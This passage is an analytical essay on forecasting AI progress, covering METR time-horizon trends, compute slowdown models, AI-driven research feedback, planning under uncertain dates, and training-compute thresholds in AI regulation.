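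Naam adds that AI is improving more slowly at real work, but this depends on the reliability required. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. Extending the same curves to 80 per cent gives hardly any growth, from about 13 minutes to 16, because OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

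Two groups of tasks and seven months of data are too little for a precise forecast. Taken at face value, the 50 per cent figures imply that AI could complete a one-month research task at OpenAI by about mid-2029, which is later than any of METR's three trends imply.

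## When the growth rate itself changes

A doubling time that changes before the milestone arrives can put the true date outside both scenarios.

Even a gradual change can do this. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The second doubling takes 0.9T, the third takes 0.81T, and n doublings together take:

total time = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

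Suppose the first doubling takes time T. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, ten doublings take about 6.5T, instead of the 10T they would take at a constant growth rate. If each takes 10 per cent longer than the last, ten doublings take about 15.9T.

| Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5T | 4.1T | 6.1T |
| 10 | 10T | 6.5T | 15.9T |
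| 20 | 20T | 8.8T | 57.3T |

In the first section, a thousandfold gain took 20 years at a constant doubling time of 24 months and 6.6 years at 8 months. The wait falls to 4.3 years if the doubling time starts at 8 months and shortens, and rises to 32 years if it starts at 24 months and lengthens.

A rate fitted to recent data still gives wrong dates if the growth rate keeps changing. In the accelerating case, the first five doublings take 0.82T each on average. A forecaster who extends that average expects the next five to take another 4.1T, but they take 2.4T.

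The doublings must stop getting shorter at this pace before 10T has passed. However many there are, their total time never exceeds 10T, so the quantity would otherwise become infinite by then.

### Why slower compute growth counts twice

METR's task time horizon has grown alongside the computing power that developers use, and that power may not keep growing as fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown would do to the horizon. Their model has two equations:

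horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for research experiments. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. A larger β means new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate as methods improve, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so efficiency ends up growing at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then, with all growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale:

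growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the effect of better algorithms found through more experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, when compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, which is close to METR's long trend. If compute growth then falls to twofold a year, algorithmic progress slows too, and the doubling time rises to 13.6 months. It would rise to only 9.1 months if algorithms kept improving at the old pace.

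The model's forecasts depend on γ staying constant as compute grows. If it does, the horizons of models built with the same methods should form a straight line when plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, and the slope should be the same in every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. Their 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks.

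The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. This could be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so larger models had less text per parameter. Correcting for that raised the figure to 95 per cent. The same slope implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval of 1.9- to 37-fold.

This test gives the forecast only limited support, because it covers just two families and the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. It also doesn't test the second equation, which is why a slowdown counts twice. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research depends on experimental compute alone, mainly because this is plausible and keeps the model simple. When they add human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

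The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the date when models can do one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

If γ falls as compute grows, the delays are longer. In a version of the model that allows for this, even one-week tasks are delayed by seven years relative to the trend. That version already looks too pessimistic if GPT-6 Astra can complete a week's work, as press reports suggest.

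The delay to 2033 also depends on the starting point. Whitfill and colleagues extended a seven-month doubling time from the models of 2025. If Astra's reported horizon is right, models would reach one-month tasks in 2027 even on METR's slowest trend, so the projected slowdown in 2028 would affect only longer tasks.

### Money, factories and building time

Developers have increased their computing power partly by buying better chips but mostly by spending more. Vladimir Nesov separates these effects in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*. He compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, and finds a 160-fold increase in computing speed, or 3.55-fold a year. Improvements in price-performance account for only about 1.4-fold a year.

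At this pace, a leading training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and doubts that anyone would pay the 2030 figure unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. Compute would increase about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

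A constant budget for two decades is an extreme assumption. If spending grew by 10 per cent a year, compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. A commenter on the post got almost the same rate from supply-side growth of 1.3-fold a year in chip production and 1.2-fold in chip efficiency. Chip makers could also cut their profit margins, but Nesov calculates that removing up to 60 per cent of a system's cost would save only 2.8 years.

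Growth in price-performance could slow. Chip makers pay for research out of sales, and AI chips are a growing part of those sales. If AI companies stopped increasing their orders, the research budgets behind the 1.4-fold rate might stop growing too.

Supply may also become harder to expand. According to the same reply, AI chips used only 5 to 10 per cent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the main manufacturer, so AI companies could increase their supply quickly by taking capacity from other customers. Once they have used that capacity, further growth requires new factories.

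Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* focuses on how long it takes to add computing power. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, so Epoch AI expects them to fund perhaps a tenfold one and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Its best guess is that every tenfold increase in computing power adds a year to the lead time.

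Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030, but Epoch AI delays the date to 2035. A delay of about five years is long for a less than 100-fold increase. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would give 2032, but Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate.

Builders can sometimes work much faster. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Developers can also move a larger share of their chips to training. Epoch AI thought this shift could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in total compute slowed.

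The effect of a compute slowdown on METR's horizon also depends on how long the slowdown takes to affect algorithmic progress. A horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, is 8.6 doublings beyond that of Claude Opus 4.5. METR's fastest and slowest trends reach it in December 2027 and mid-2030. If compute growth falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year at the start of 2029 and the growth of the horizon falls in proportion, the later date moves to August 2034.

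But Whitfill and colleagues assume the horizon responds immediately. According to another reply to Nesov's post, laboratories would need time to make full use of the chips they already had, so a sharp slowdown by 2029 would not make progress obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. With a lag that long, even the slow trend would reach year-long tasks on schedule in 2030.

### Software that speeds up its own improvement

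The growth rate could also rise if AI systems take over research on AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate average growth over the next decade with and without this feedback:

| Yearly growth | Rate at the time | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2-fold | 8-fold |
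| Algorithmic efficiency over ten years | 59,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 1 billion-fold |

(The 59,000-fold figure simply extends the threefold rate for ten years.)

Neither scenario continues the existing rate of threefold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold saving in training compute takes 6.3 years, compared with 10 years without feedback and 3.3 years with it. The table may also make growth look too smooth. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that most of the progress could happen in a short part of the decade.

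The twofold rate follows from slower compute growth. Training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity supply. Each tenfold increase in compute has come with about a 5.4-fold gain in efficiency. At that ratio, four more tenfold increases would give a gain of about 800-fold, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round up to 1,000.

For the eightfold rate, they add another millionfold gain from feedback. They support this by estimating that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and by arguing that the best possible algorithms would be much more efficient than the brain. So the eightfold rate reflects how much room they think there is for improvement, and they haven't measured any feedback that fast.

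Feedback alone doesn't guarantee acceleration. The photocopier saved researchers time, including those at Xerox who were designing the next photocopier, but this effect soon died out. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that acceleration continues only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the efficiency of the software. If the first AI researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress speeds up briefly and then fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of sustained acceleration at roughly even once AI can do the research.

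The compute-slowdown model already contains this condition. Its λ/β is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once, so the threshold is 1. The OpenAI estimate for doubling both researchers and experimental compute is 0.95, just below the threshold. If AI supplied more researchers but no more chips, the same estimates would give only 0.64.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a shortage of chips need not stop the feedback. Better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so the same hardware can run more of them. Software progress could then plausibly keep accelerating even if the amount of hardware stayed constant. Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and they say their forecast holds only until it begins. Evidence on how much research a fixed stock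 of chips can support would therefore do more to settle the dispute than fitting another curve to METR's chart.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the condition as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the absolute yearly improvement in efficiency by more than 1 per cent, with human labour and compute held constant. If e is this elasticity, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−e) times as long as the last.

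An elasticity of about 1.15 makes each doubling 10 per cent shorter than the one before, as in the example at the start of this section, while an elasticity of 0.86 makes each one 10 per cent longer. Ten doublings take 6.5 times the initial doubling time in the first case and 15.9 times in the second, so a forecaster would need to measure the elasticity precisely to know which to expect.

The elasticity can also change, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of a training system than others. Suppose two parts each use half the compute, and AI cuts one part's compute to almost nothing. Total efficiency almost doubles, and further gains then have to come from the other part. This brings a milestone forward by only about one doubling time.

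### The strength of the feedback in 2026

In the same paper, Tom Cunningham of METR and his co-authors roughly estimate the feedback so far. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so if each point raised research effort by 15 per cent, doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort. They also assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency again, which makes 15 per cent per point the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

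They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is roughly 9 per cent compounded over 16 points. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

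The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from people's own impressions and engineering is only part of research, so it makes the feedback look stronger than it is. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase in the effect of each point, and the paper argues that this effect has probably been growing.

The threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess once post-training is included, each doubling of research effort produces about 2.1 doublings of efficiency. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. If research effort has also been growing tenfold, the threshold returns to 15 per cent. The finding that feedback is still too weak therefore depends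 on both growth rates.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors describe the calibration as a very loose first draft. They discuss several possible bottlenecks, including data, compute and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI companies are using more AI in their research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures suggest that researchers find the agents useful, but they measure an input to research, and spending can grow much faster than the research it produces.

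Measures of output are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this overstates the real gain in productivity. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with its staff's. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Choosing well between research options is closer to what the feedback requires than writing more code.

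METR has tested whether agents can make such improvements on their own. It used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training had become 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work, for each further 1 per cent improvement. At that price, $10,000 would buy about 4 per cent. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

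That was a hard test, because people had already found most of the easy improvements. But a laboratory would be in the same position if its agents quickly used up the easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging fruit. A laboratory with such agents would see a burst of progress when it first used them, and another only when better agents could find harder improvements.

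Ramez Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, which also suggests weak feedback. As long as OpenAI's agents are unreliable even on short tasks, researchers have to check the agents' work, which limits how much time the agents can save.

The pace of model releases is a less direct sign. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says that the rapid improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and then Mythos Preview may be the start of an acceleration, but that it is too early to tell. Mythos is a single data point, and its ability may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't repeat. In that case the jump would be a temporary effect of spending, and the limits on compute would still apply.

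In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8 per cent. If the growth rate tripled, any remaining gain in effective compute would take a third as long.

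## What two dates can bound, and how to act on them

In each of the six cases, a forecaster could give two dates for the same milestone. The slower date was between 1.4 and 3.9 times as far away as the faster one. But the growth rate was clearly the main cause of the spread in only two cases, Biological Anchors and METR's time horizon:

| Quantity and milestone | Competing rates | Slow wait ÷ fast wait | Main source of the spread | Outcome so far |
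|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar, until it matches a brain for a worker's wage | Doubling every 14 or 56 months | 3.9 | Starting price and target | A 2025 graphics card passes the easiest target but not the hardest |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, hundredfold gain | Doubling every 1.7 or 2.46 years | 1.4 | Definition (number format, prices, weighting) | Open |
| Operations per joule, until Landauer's limit | Doubling every 1.57 or 2.6 years | 1.7 | Rate and target, about equally | The slower rate fits 2000 to 2016; most recent estimates lie in between |
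| Effective compute, until transformative AI | 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold a year | 1.9 | Rate of algorithmic progress | Growth has been close to the faster rate; the milestone is open |
| Training compute for a fixed result, thousandfold saving | 3-fold or 60-fold a year | 3.7 | Definition of progress | Open |
| METR's time horizon, until one-month tasks | Doubling every 196.5 or 88.6 days | 2.2 | Rate | Models of 2026 are closer to the faster trend |

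In both cases where the rate mattered most, the faster rate has been more accurate so far. That is weak evidence for preferring fast rates in general, because both cases cover the same few years, when AI companies were increasing their spending quickly, and in the energy case progress slowed.

### When two dates bound the truth

The true date will fall between the two projected dates if four conditions hold. Both growth rates must measure the same quantity, and the average rate until the milestone must lie between them. The target and the starting level must be fixed, and growth must not reach a ceiling before the milestone.

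The threefold and 60-fold rates for training efficiency measure different quantities, so measuring either more precisely would not close the gap between their dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, gives a more extreme example. In a survey it cites, the experts' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Someone who treated those dates as a range would mistake the 69-year gap between two different events for uncertainty about one.

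Biological Anchors got the average rate wrong, because algorithmic efficiency grew faster than either Cotra or the superforecasters expected. The relevant average is the number of doublings per year over the whole wait, so growth can leave the range for a while and the milestone can still arrive between the two dates. For example, a thousandfold gain takes 6.6 years if the quantity doubles every 8 months and 19.9 years if it doubles every 24 months. If it doubles every 6 months for two years and every 24 months after that, the gain takes 13.9 years. For the same reason, METR's two dates for one-month tasks could still bound the true date, even though the first models of 2026 beat both trends.

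The true date can fall outside the range between two forecasts, even when they come from different methods. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that assume costs fall at a constant yearly rate with forecasts from Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so a forecaster who took one date from each would usually have been too early with both or too late with both.

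AI Impacts had no fixed target or starting level, and the date when hardware reaches Landauer's limit depends on how many bits are erased, which is unknown. In these cases a forecaster needs at least four dates, one for each combination of growth rate and target.

Ceilings matter most for chips, whose speed and energy efficiency may both level off before reaching the milestone. A forecaster can check for this before choosing a growth rate by comparing the milestone with the lowest credible ceiling.

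### Reporting or weighting the dates

The simplest way to use a disputed range is to report both dates and leave the weighting to the reader, as METR's researchers did in 2025 with their dates for one-month tasks. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, because military planners also prepare for contingencies without agreeing on their probability. But two dates alone don't help anyone with a limited budget decide how much to prepare for the early date, and many readers will assume the midpoint.

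A forecaster can weight the two dates to get a single answer, but the answer depends on what they average. Suppose doubling times of 8 and 24 months seem equally likely. Their average is 16 months, so a thousandfold gain takes 13.3 years. Averaging the growth rates instead, 1.5 and 0.5 doublings a year, gives one doubling a year, so the gain takes 10 years. Averaging the yearly growth factors, 2.83 and 1.41, gives 9.2 years.

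The first two averages correspond to different growth paths. If half of the ten doublings happen at each rate, the wait is 13.3 years. If each rate instead holds for half of the time, the wait is 10 years, because more of the doublings happen during the fast half.

If one of the rates is right for the whole period, the milestone arrives after either 6.6 or 19.9 years. The average wait is 13.3 years, but someone who plans for year 13 would be more than six years early or late. It is more useful to state the probabilities directly, in this case a 50 per cent chance that the milestone arrives within seven years.

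The weights are usually a matter of judgement. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow rate to the fast one shortens the average wait by 1.3 years. For a price or an efficiency, past forecasts can help set the weights. For human-level AI, Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record because the event hasn't happened. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

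### Error bars from past forecasts

A forecaster can avoid choosing weights by measuring how wrong similar forecasts have been. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. They assume that the logarithm of a cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. K is the typical size of a shock. The forecaster takes the average yearly change over the past m years and extends it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of the forecast, in logarithms, is:

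expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true rate. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate. It grows faster with distance than τ does, and shrinks with more data. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for K also being an estimate.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond went back to each possible year in their data and forecast later costs from the five most recent yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because the shocks weren't independent. A year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a correlation parameter, θ, and replaced τ + τ²/m with:

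[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the formula matched the observed errors well at nearly all distances.

Two technologies that have improved at similar rates can have very different error bars. The cost of transistors fell by about 39 per cent a year and the cost of DRAM, a type of computer memory, by about 36 per cent, but K was 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM. With almost 40 years of data on each, the formula gives an 80 per cent range of about 7 to 13 years for a hundredfold fall in the cost of transistors, and about 6 to 18 years for DRAM.

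The same method shows that the two-scenario range for AI chips is narrow. The slower scenario uses a doubling time of 2.46 years, which Epoch AI fitted to 15 years of data. Across the technologies they studied, Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement came with larger shocks, and their fitted line gives a K of about 0.23 for this rate. A hundredfold gain then has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 10 years, a 50 per cent chance within 16 and a 90 per cent chance within 31. On this rough calculation, the true wait has only about a one-in-three chance of falling between the two scenarios' 11 and 16 years, mostly because neither scenario allows for progress slower than 2.46 years per doubling.

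Farmer and Lafond also tested how much history to use, and their errors kept falling as they increased it from 4 to 16 years. This suggests that a long trend usually predicts costs better than a recent one, which gives some support to METR's trend since 2019. However, METR measures ability rather than cost, and that trend has so far predicted less accurately than the one since 2024.

The method has other weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, so their error bars apply to technologies already known to be getting cheaper. They didn't model sudden changes in the trend, although the past forecast errors include the effects of some. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than predicted. The formula also can't correct a wrong target or predict a physical limit.

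### The smallest worst-case regret

Planners can make some decisions without assigning a probability to each date. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action would have, given what later happened. A cautious planner can work out the largest possible regret for each action and choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a government wants a testing laboratory to be ready when AI reaches a milestone that is 6.6 or 19.9 years away. Each year that the laboratory is ready too early costs one unit of money. Each year that it is late does L units of damage. The largest possible regret is smallest when the laboratory is ready after:

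(slow wait + L × fast wait) / (1 + L)

If a year of delay is as bad as a year of unnecessary upkeep, the government should aim for 13.3 years, halfway between the two dates. If delay is five times as bad, it should aim for 8.9 years. If delay is ten times as bad, it should aim for 7.9 years.

This rule ignores how likely each date is, so one extreme scenario can change the decision. If delay is five times as costly as upkeep, adding a scenario in which the milestone arrives in two years means the laboratory should be ready in 5 years instead of 8.9. The answer is the same whether the new scenario has a probability of 40 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Planners therefore still need to judge which scenarios are likely enough to include.

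They also have to agree on L. Sarma and colleagues describe both sides of this disagreement for advanced AI. People who plan for early dates argue that preparing too late could mean dangerous systems are used without safeguards, while preparing too early would still leave a country with trained experts and testing facilities it could use. Critics reply that early regulation does harms that are hard to see, because it can favour large companies over startups and prevent research that nobody can count. They add that the fear of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of precaution.

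Sarma and colleagues recommend seeking measures that are useful whichever date is right, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. For other policies, the date to plan for depends on the purpose. They would plan security measures for the earlier date and support research continuously. Help for displaced workers could wait for visible effects on jobs, provided governments had already set up the programmes to deliver it. This advice is sensible for measures that are fairly cheap or easy to reverse, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt a costly measure that makes sense only if the early date is right.

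### How long it takes to tell two rates apart

Sometimes the best action is to wait for better evidence, and a forecaster can estimate how long that would take. Two growth rates that start from the same level drift apart at a steady pace. Write W for the ratio between the upper and lower ends of a measurement's uncertainty interval. The two predictions are too far apart for one such interval to contain both after:

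time = log₂(W) / (1/d_fast − 1/d_slow)

Here d_fast and d_slow are the two doubling times, which are 88.6 and 196.5 days for METR's trends. After six months, the trends' predictions differ by a factor of 2.2. But the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, which had the longest horizon in METR's original series, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5. The trends take about 14 months to diverge by that much, which is early 2027 if counted from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

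On the faster trend, models also reach one-month tasks in early 2027, so anyone waiting for a single measurement of this quality to confirm that trend would get confirmation at about the time models reach the milestone. If METR narrowed the interval, reducing W from 6.5 to 2.5, the trends would separate sooner, in seven months. Comparing several models also helps because random errors partly cancel out, but an error in the task set would affect all of them.

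The formula also helps explain how Koomey could miss a slowdown in energy-efficiency gains for years. Machines released in the same year differed by a factor of two or three, and with that much noise, it takes four to six years to distinguish a doubling time of 1.57 years from one of 2.6 years. For the price-performance of AI chips, distinguishing a doubling time of 1.7 years from one of 2.46 years would take five and a half years if measurements were uncertain by a factor of two.

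More data won't resolve a dispute about definitions, such as the one over training efficiency. Before waiting for evidence, a forecaster should check that both sides would accept the same measurement as a test.

Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on observations that would prompt a review of the plan. For example, planners should revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. But Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic responses to such thresholds. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, and no single result of this kind changed policy dramatically.

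### A compute threshold for a fixed capability

The choice between rates matters for laws that regulate AI by training compute, which legislators use as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the government has since revoked the order.

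Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties in enforcing such limits. A threshold that is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of capability has to fall as fast as algorithmic efficiency rises. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the disputed rates give very different schedules:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for the threshold to fall tenfold | Threshold after two years |
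|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60-fold | Under 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

Which row to use depends on the law's purpose. The catch-up rates of 16- and 60-fold are relevant if the law is meant to stop anyone from building a model with a certain capability, while the lower rates fit better if it is meant to catch the first model with that capability.

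Proposed starting limits on training runs also differ. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would prohibit training runs above a set size, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Algorithms would make up this thousandfold difference in 6.3 years if they improved threefold a year, or in 1.7 years if they improved 60-fold a year.

Developers can also keep a model below the training threshold by using more compute when it answers questions. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts, a hundredfold reduction equal to more than four years of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate. The EU and US rules both left this kind of compute out of their thresholds. Even with an accurate rate, a formula that lowered the training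 threshold every year would not account for it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites experts who recommend instead raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. This makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold that tracks the frontier has to rise tenfold every 17 months, whereas one that tracks a fixed capability has to fall tenfold every 25 months even at the slowest rate in the table. Regulators need to choose between these aims before the dispute over efficiency matters.

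Lawmakers who want to track a capability could lower the compute threshold automatically at one of the disputed rates, but lowering it too slowly or too fast would cause serious problems. If the threshold falls threefold a year and the true rate is 60-fold, then after two years developers can reach the regulated capability with 1/400 of the threshold compute. If the threshold falls too fast, it covers many models that the law was not meant to cover. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

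Frequent reviews avoid much of this risk. Over six months, efficiency improves 1.7-fold at the slow rate and 7.7-fold at the fast one, compared with 9-fold and 3,600-fold over two years. A regulator who tests the best models below the threshold every six months, and adjusts the threshold to match the results, faces a much smaller worst case than one who waits two years. The regulator also doesn't have to decide which rate is right. The AI Act would allow this approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Article 51(3) provides for updates to the threshold but sets no formula for them.

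### How many models exceed 10^26 FLOP

Regulators also need to know how many models a threshold will cover. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI forecast the number of notable AI models that would exceed various levels of training compute. It counted each new training run once, so later versions built on the same base model didn't add to the total. It then varied three inputs to produce a conservative, a median and an aggressive scenario:

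| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

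Epoch AI tested the method by forecasting the number of models released in 2024. Across four thresholds, the forecasts were off by an average of 5 models using data up to 2022 and 8.5 using data up to 2019. Those errors are small compared with the gap between 10 and 80.

So far, fewer models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP than even the conservative scenario projected. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and ends in mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI marks as speculative. A later summary, which links to data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. These sources therefore identify at most three models above 10^26 FLOP, while the median scenario projected 10 by the start of 2026.

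The true number is probably higher. Epoch AI couldn't estimate the compute of several models on its list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI companies often publish too little to make an estimate possible. They have enough chips for more runs of this size. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 Nvidia H100s if it lasts 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier.

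There are also good reasons why companies may have trained fewer very large models than Epoch AI expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than the model before it. Developers had found that extra training in reasoning gave similar gains for much less compute, and they needed their chips to serve customers and run experiments. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI didn't expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

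The low count therefore doesn't support the assumptions behind the conservative scenario. In that scenario, few models pass 10^26 FLOP because disappointing progress leads investors to stop building larger clusters, but companies actually kept buying chips and used more of them for other purposes. Epoch AI had warned that it couldn't predict how the compute spent on answering questions would affect training. A regulator who took the low count as a sign of slow investment would underestimate how quickly the number could rise once companies decide to train larger models again.

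GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the AI Act's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI listed 33 such models in mid-2025, so the total would have to grow 1.4- to 1.9-fold a year to reach that range. That count is uncertain too, because Epoch AI found another 22 models that might be above the threshold. Regulators could replace these estimates with figures from developers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that existing rules rely on companies to report their own compute.
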